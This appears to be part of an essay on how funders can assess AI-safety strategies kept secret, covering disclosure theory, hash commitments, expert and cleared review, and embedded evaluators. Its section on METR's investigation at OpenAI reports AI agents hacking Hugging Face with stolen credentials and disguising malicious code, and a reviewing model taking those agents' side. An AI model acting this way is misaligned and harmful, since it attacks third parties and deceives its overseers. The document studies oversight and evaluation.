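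Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Suppose the quality of strategies is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and disclosing a strategy reduces its planner's payoff by *c*. If strategies below some quality *t* stay hidden, funders will value a hidden strategy at the average, *t*/2. A planner whose strategy has quality *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing it and *t*/2 by hiding it. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so strategies below 2*c* stay hidden. At *c* = 0.2, strategies below 0.4 stay hidden and funders value them at 0.2. A planner whose strategy has quality 0.3 would get 0.1 by disclosing it and 0.2 by hiding it, and so hides it.

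A fixed cost is a reasonable way to model the time it takes to write a strategy down or have lawyers check it, but not an information hazard, because a better idea may also do more damage in the wrong hands. Suppose instead that disclosure reduces a strategy's quality by a fraction *k*. If everyone stays silent, funders value every strategy at 0.5, and the planner with the best strategy would get 1 − *k* by disclosing it. Once *k* reaches one half, even that planner gains nothing by disclosing, so universal silence is a possible equilibrium. But if funders assumed that every hidden strategy was worthless, planners would still disclose theirs. So when *k* is at least one half, what funders can infer from silence depends partly on what they and the planners expect of each other.

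Planners also differ in how much they need secrecy. Suppose half of them can't publish at all and the rest could publish without any downside. Those who could publish but whose strategies score below about 0.41 will stay silent, because readers can't tell them from planners who have to, and the strategies kept secret will average about 0.41. If only 10% of planners couldn't publish, that average would fall to about 0.24. A funder should therefore be more forgiving of silence about methods of finding hidden chips, where secrecy is often necessary, than about a campaign for a new law.

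All these results assume that planners can stay silent but can't lie, and that funders can verify whatever a planner discloses. They also assume that planners know how good their strategies are and want funders to think well of them. Strategies for reducing AI risk fit these assumptions badly. Publication lets people check a planner's reasoning, but nobody can observe how an untried strategy would turn out. A planner who overrates a poor strategy will be eager to publish it, and a planner with secure funding may not care what outsiders think. Silence is therefore weaker evidence about a strategy than about a product that buyers could test, so funders need other evidence.

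### What a planner can prove without publishing

Six kinds of evidence could help, and none of them proves that a strategy will work.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | The planner has done good work before | Whether this strategy is any good |
| Partial disclosure | The published parts make sense | Whether the hidden part works |
| Hash published in advance | The planner had this exact text by a certain date | Whether the text is any good |
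| Confidential expert review | Qualified people read the strategy and reached a verdict | Whether they were independent and what they missed |
| Cleared government review | The same, for state secrets | Whether officials will act on the verdict |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company does what it claims to do | Whether that is enough to prevent a catastrophe |

The charitable funder Open Philanthropy relied on both a track record and expert review when considering grants to MIRI. In 2016 it asked its technical advisers and outside academics to assess MIRI's research. Despite strong reservations about what they found, it gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million over three years, largely because a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody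 has yet proved or disproved.

Open Philanthropy continued to support MIRI after it stopped publishing most of its results, and in April 2020 announced a grant of $7.7 million over two years, MIRI's largest up to then. Eight months later, Soares admitted that a favourite secret project had largely failed. MIRI's earlier published papers were good evidence of its ability, but they could not show whether a different project was going well.

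People who compared AI safety charities for the public had less evidence about MIRI, because they relied mostly on published research and MIRI now published little. A researcher whom MIRI funded thought it was fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but saw no reason to disqualify one that also did secret work. Some of a donor's money would produce nothing visible, just as some of it pays for administration, but the organisation could still be the best choice. By this standard, secret work earns no credit, so MIRI's public research had to justify its whole budget. Someone else doubted that secrecy had much reduced scrutiny of MIRI, since few outsiders had engaged with its work when it was open.

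A funder can often learn more from partial disclosure than from a track record. A planner can usually publish the end state, the resources the strategy needs, what other people would have to do and what evidence would show it had failed. The planner can also demonstrate a result without explaining the method. Suppose a group says it has a secret way to find hidden AI chips. A government could put a cluster of chips in one of ten buildings and ask the group which one. A guess would be right 10% of the time, but three correct answers in a row would happen by luck only one time in a thousand. The test would not show that the method works against a country trying hard to defeat it.

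A planner still chooses which parts of a strategy to publish, so the theory of disclosure applies to the parts withheld. If the planner describes the technical side in detail but keeps the political side secret, readers should suspect that the political side is weaker, unless there is an obvious reason to hide it.

### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same string, or to reconstruct a long, unpredictable document from its string. A planner can therefore publish the string now and the strategy years later. Anyone can then run the function on the strategy and check that the result matches the published string.

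This proves that the planner had the exact text by the date the string appeared. It would help settle arguments about who predicted what, such as whether Yudkowsky had said in advance that Anthropic's pledge was empty. It doesn't show whether the strategy is any good, because any text can be hashed.

A careless or dishonest planner can also misuse the method. If the document is just "yes" or "no", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. The planner should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it. A dishonest planner could publish many hashes and later reveal only the best document. Five yes-or-no predictions have 32 possible combinations, so someone who published a hash of each could always reveal one perfect forecast. Readers should ask how many hashes a planner has published and whether the planner has promised to reveal all the documents.

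Hashes are more useful when combined with a review. Reviewers who approve a secret strategy can publish the hash of the version they read. If the planner later changes the text, nobody can pass off the new version as the one the reviewers approved.

### Confidential review by experts

A confidential reviewer reads what the public can't and reports a conclusion. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see, which lets sceptical readers decide how much to discount them.

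METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise with four AI companies, each of which gave METR access to the most capable models it was using internally. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers learn much more from such a statement than from unexplained gaps, although they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

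Sharing a secret strategy with a reviewer who can't protect it adds to the danger that the secrecy was meant to prevent. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some of the necessary precautions. METR's researchers can view records only from the models they have permission to study, its computers run only approved programs, and staff can log in to most services only from approved devices. A small organisation with a secret strategy may struggle to find a reviewer with both this level of security and the right expertise.

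### The cleared review of a nuclear war plan

Governments have long asked people with security clearances to review secret plans. One consequential review covered SIOP-62, the first American plan to combine the nuclear forces of the Air Force and the Navy in a single attack. Military planners in Omaha prepared the plan in 1960. It called for using more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies if the United States had time to launch its whole force.

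In November 1960, President Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha to examine the plan. George Rathjens, who went with him, looked for a Soviet city similar to Hiroshima and found that the planners had assigned it one 4.5-megaton bomb followed by three 1.1-megaton bombs. Together they had about 500 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Kistiakowsky reported that the plan would cause far more destruction than its purpose required. One reason was that the planners counted the damage from blast but not from fire.

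Eisenhower was disturbed but approved the plan in December. In 1961, civilians in the Kennedy administration, including the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reviewed it and found it dangerously rigid. It gave the president hardly any choice of targets and called for attacking China even if China had taken no part in the war. The next version, which took effect in 1962, offered more options.

Outsiders with security clearances therefore found serious faults in a plan that its own planners considered ready. The president had sent them, and the planners could neither choose them nor turn them away, an advantage that few reviewers of AI strategies have. The plan still remained in force for more than a year after the first review, and the public could not press for changes because it did not know what the reviewers had found. Kistiakowsky had helped design the first atomic bombs and accepted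 the aim of deterring the Soviet Union. He was well placed to notice that the plan used too many weapons, but his job was not to ask whether the country should rely on nuclear weapons at all.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what access outsiders could get to an AI company in the summer of 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis but limited the dates they could examine.

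METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. They agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. Anyone judging OpenAI's safety strategy would most need to know these three things.

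The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to the model too. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except a general account of the terms. For example, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

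METR's access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned for two days and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. METR estimates that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. A reviewer who had accepted the first selection would have written a worse report, possibly without realizing it.

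In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one critic said that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove passages and could refuse access next time. The critic praised the investigators but objected to the terms they worked under, and wanted them to have powers closer to those of the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Another reader thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's own account. Both are right. The report is good evidence about what the agents did in one week, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI's approach to safety is sound.

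### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company for a long time. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and wants them to report incidents and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

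The arrangement at Anthropic began in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. Other METR researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

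A team that stays on site can follow up on something odd it notices. METR could not easily do this when it had to justify each question to the four companies in advance.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their basic design) remain off limits. The architecture matters for safety because it can determine whether a model reasons in text that people can read. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its rivals, but that it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Mowshowitz concludes that AI companies are doing something good but have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to hide.

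Even evaluators with complete access could answer only part of the question. Embedded evaluators can find out whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. They are much less able to judge whether a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer, because that depends on how rivals and governments react, and Anthropic's internal systems contain little evidence about those reactions. An outsider with no special access can study them almost as well.

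### Who chooses the reviewers

A planner who chooses the reviewers can make approval almost meaningless, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good strategies but also 30% of bad ones. In the earlier example, a secret strategy had a 22% chance of being good. Approval from one reviewer picked by the funder would raise that to about 43%. But if the planner privately consulted five reviewers and mentioned only one who approved, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the five would approve a bad strategy, so the reported approval would raise the probability only to about 25%.

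AI companies currently choose who reviews them. Experts quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, see this as a threat to the reviewers' independence. Payment is another such threat. METR accepts no money from companies for its risk assessments, but they give it free access to their models, and it used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI.

Access may influence a reviewer more than money does. METR says it knew during its investigation that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to trust it, but any reviewer who needs the company's permission to return would face the same pressure. A law could remove much of that pressure by requiring companies to admit reviewers,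 as Amodei proposes, and letting a public body assign them. The voluntary White House accord also calls for independent reviews, but RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes that it doesn't explain how they should work. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access and protection for auditors against retaliation.

Small groups with secret strategies need a simpler way to choose a reviewer. A funder could propose five qualified reviewers and let the planner reject two for security reasons. This would give the planner some protection against leaks but no way to search for a friendly reviewer.

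### What reviewers may publish

A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw but can't mention it gives the public false reassurance. According to the Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish in early October 2026. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

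Anthropic now has three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR, at the highest level, has similar publishing rights and much wider access. At both upper levels, Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information, but evaluators can say publicly that they disagree with a removal as long as they don't reveal what was removed. That right is valuable because it makes an unjustified removal embarrassing for Anthropic. When an evaluator at the lowest level publishes a favourable review, the public can't tell whether Anthropic would have blocked an unfavourable one.

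Sometimes the information a planner needs to keep secret also explains the risk, as when a commercially valuable training method is the reason a model is dangerous. The reviewer should then at least be able to publish an overall verdict and say how confident it is. A planner who won't accept even that wants credit for being reviewed without risking a bad verdict in public.

### Reviewers who think like the planner

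Agreement among reviewers is much weaker evidence if they share the same assumptions. Three independent approvals from reviewers with the accuracy described above would raise the probability that the secret strategy was good from 22% to about 84%. If the reviewers would always reach the same verdict, three approvals would raise it only to 43%, the same as a single approval.

People with the expertise to review an AI strategy often come from the same small field as the planner. They may have read the same essays, worked at the same organisations and adopted the same views on timelines. Six reviewers who all believe that alignment is very hard might thoroughly check a secret plan to halt AI development but never ask whether the halt is necessary. At least one reviewer should therefore favour a different strategy, even though such a reviewer may be harder to trust with a secret.

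The OpenAI investigation faced a version of this problem. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked for a second analysis, which suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. If secret strategies become too long and technical for people to read, reviewers will need AI from a different developer, or at least people to check a sample without AI.

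### How much support to give in the meantime

A funder may have to decide before any review is finished. Suppose a secret strategy is worth 10 points if it is good and nothing if it is bad, while the best public alternative is worth 3. If the secret strategy has a 22% chance of being good, it is worth 2.2 points on average, so the funder should choose the alternative. An approval from a reviewer the funder picked would raise that average to 4.3 and change the decision. An approval the planner found by asking five reviewers would raise it only to 2.5, so the funder should still choose the alternative.

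The independent review has a 41% chance of ending in approval, so before the result is known it is worth about half a point to the funder. Anyone considering a large grant can therefore afford to spend a good deal on a proper review.

The standard should be much higher for a strategy that could do serious harm. If a bad secret strategy would do 5 points of harm instead of none, the funder would need to be more than 53% confident that it was good. One independent approval would not be enough. A funder who can't read a strategy has good reason to refuse it altogether if it would affect everyone, as disabling other people's computers would.

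A researcher with an excellent public record may deserve a salary to explore ideas that are too dangerous to publish. But it doesn't follow that other organisations should change their plans because the researcher says unpublished results make those plans hopeless. Paying the salary risks some money, while one undetected mistake could mislead every organisation that relies on the same hidden argument.

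Allies who can't read a strategy can still find out whether it conflicts with their own. Both sides could show their plans to someone they both trust, who would tell them only whether the plans conflict. This would have exposed the conflict between the chip register and the secret shutdown campaign in the earlier example.

A funder who supports a secret strategy can pay for one year at a time and ask the planner to write down in advance what should happen by the end of each year. If the predictions are sensitive, the planner can publish a cryptographic hash of them and show the text to a reviewer when the year is over. The funder can also insist that, if the project fails, a reviewer who has read the strategy may warn other researchers against repeating its approach.
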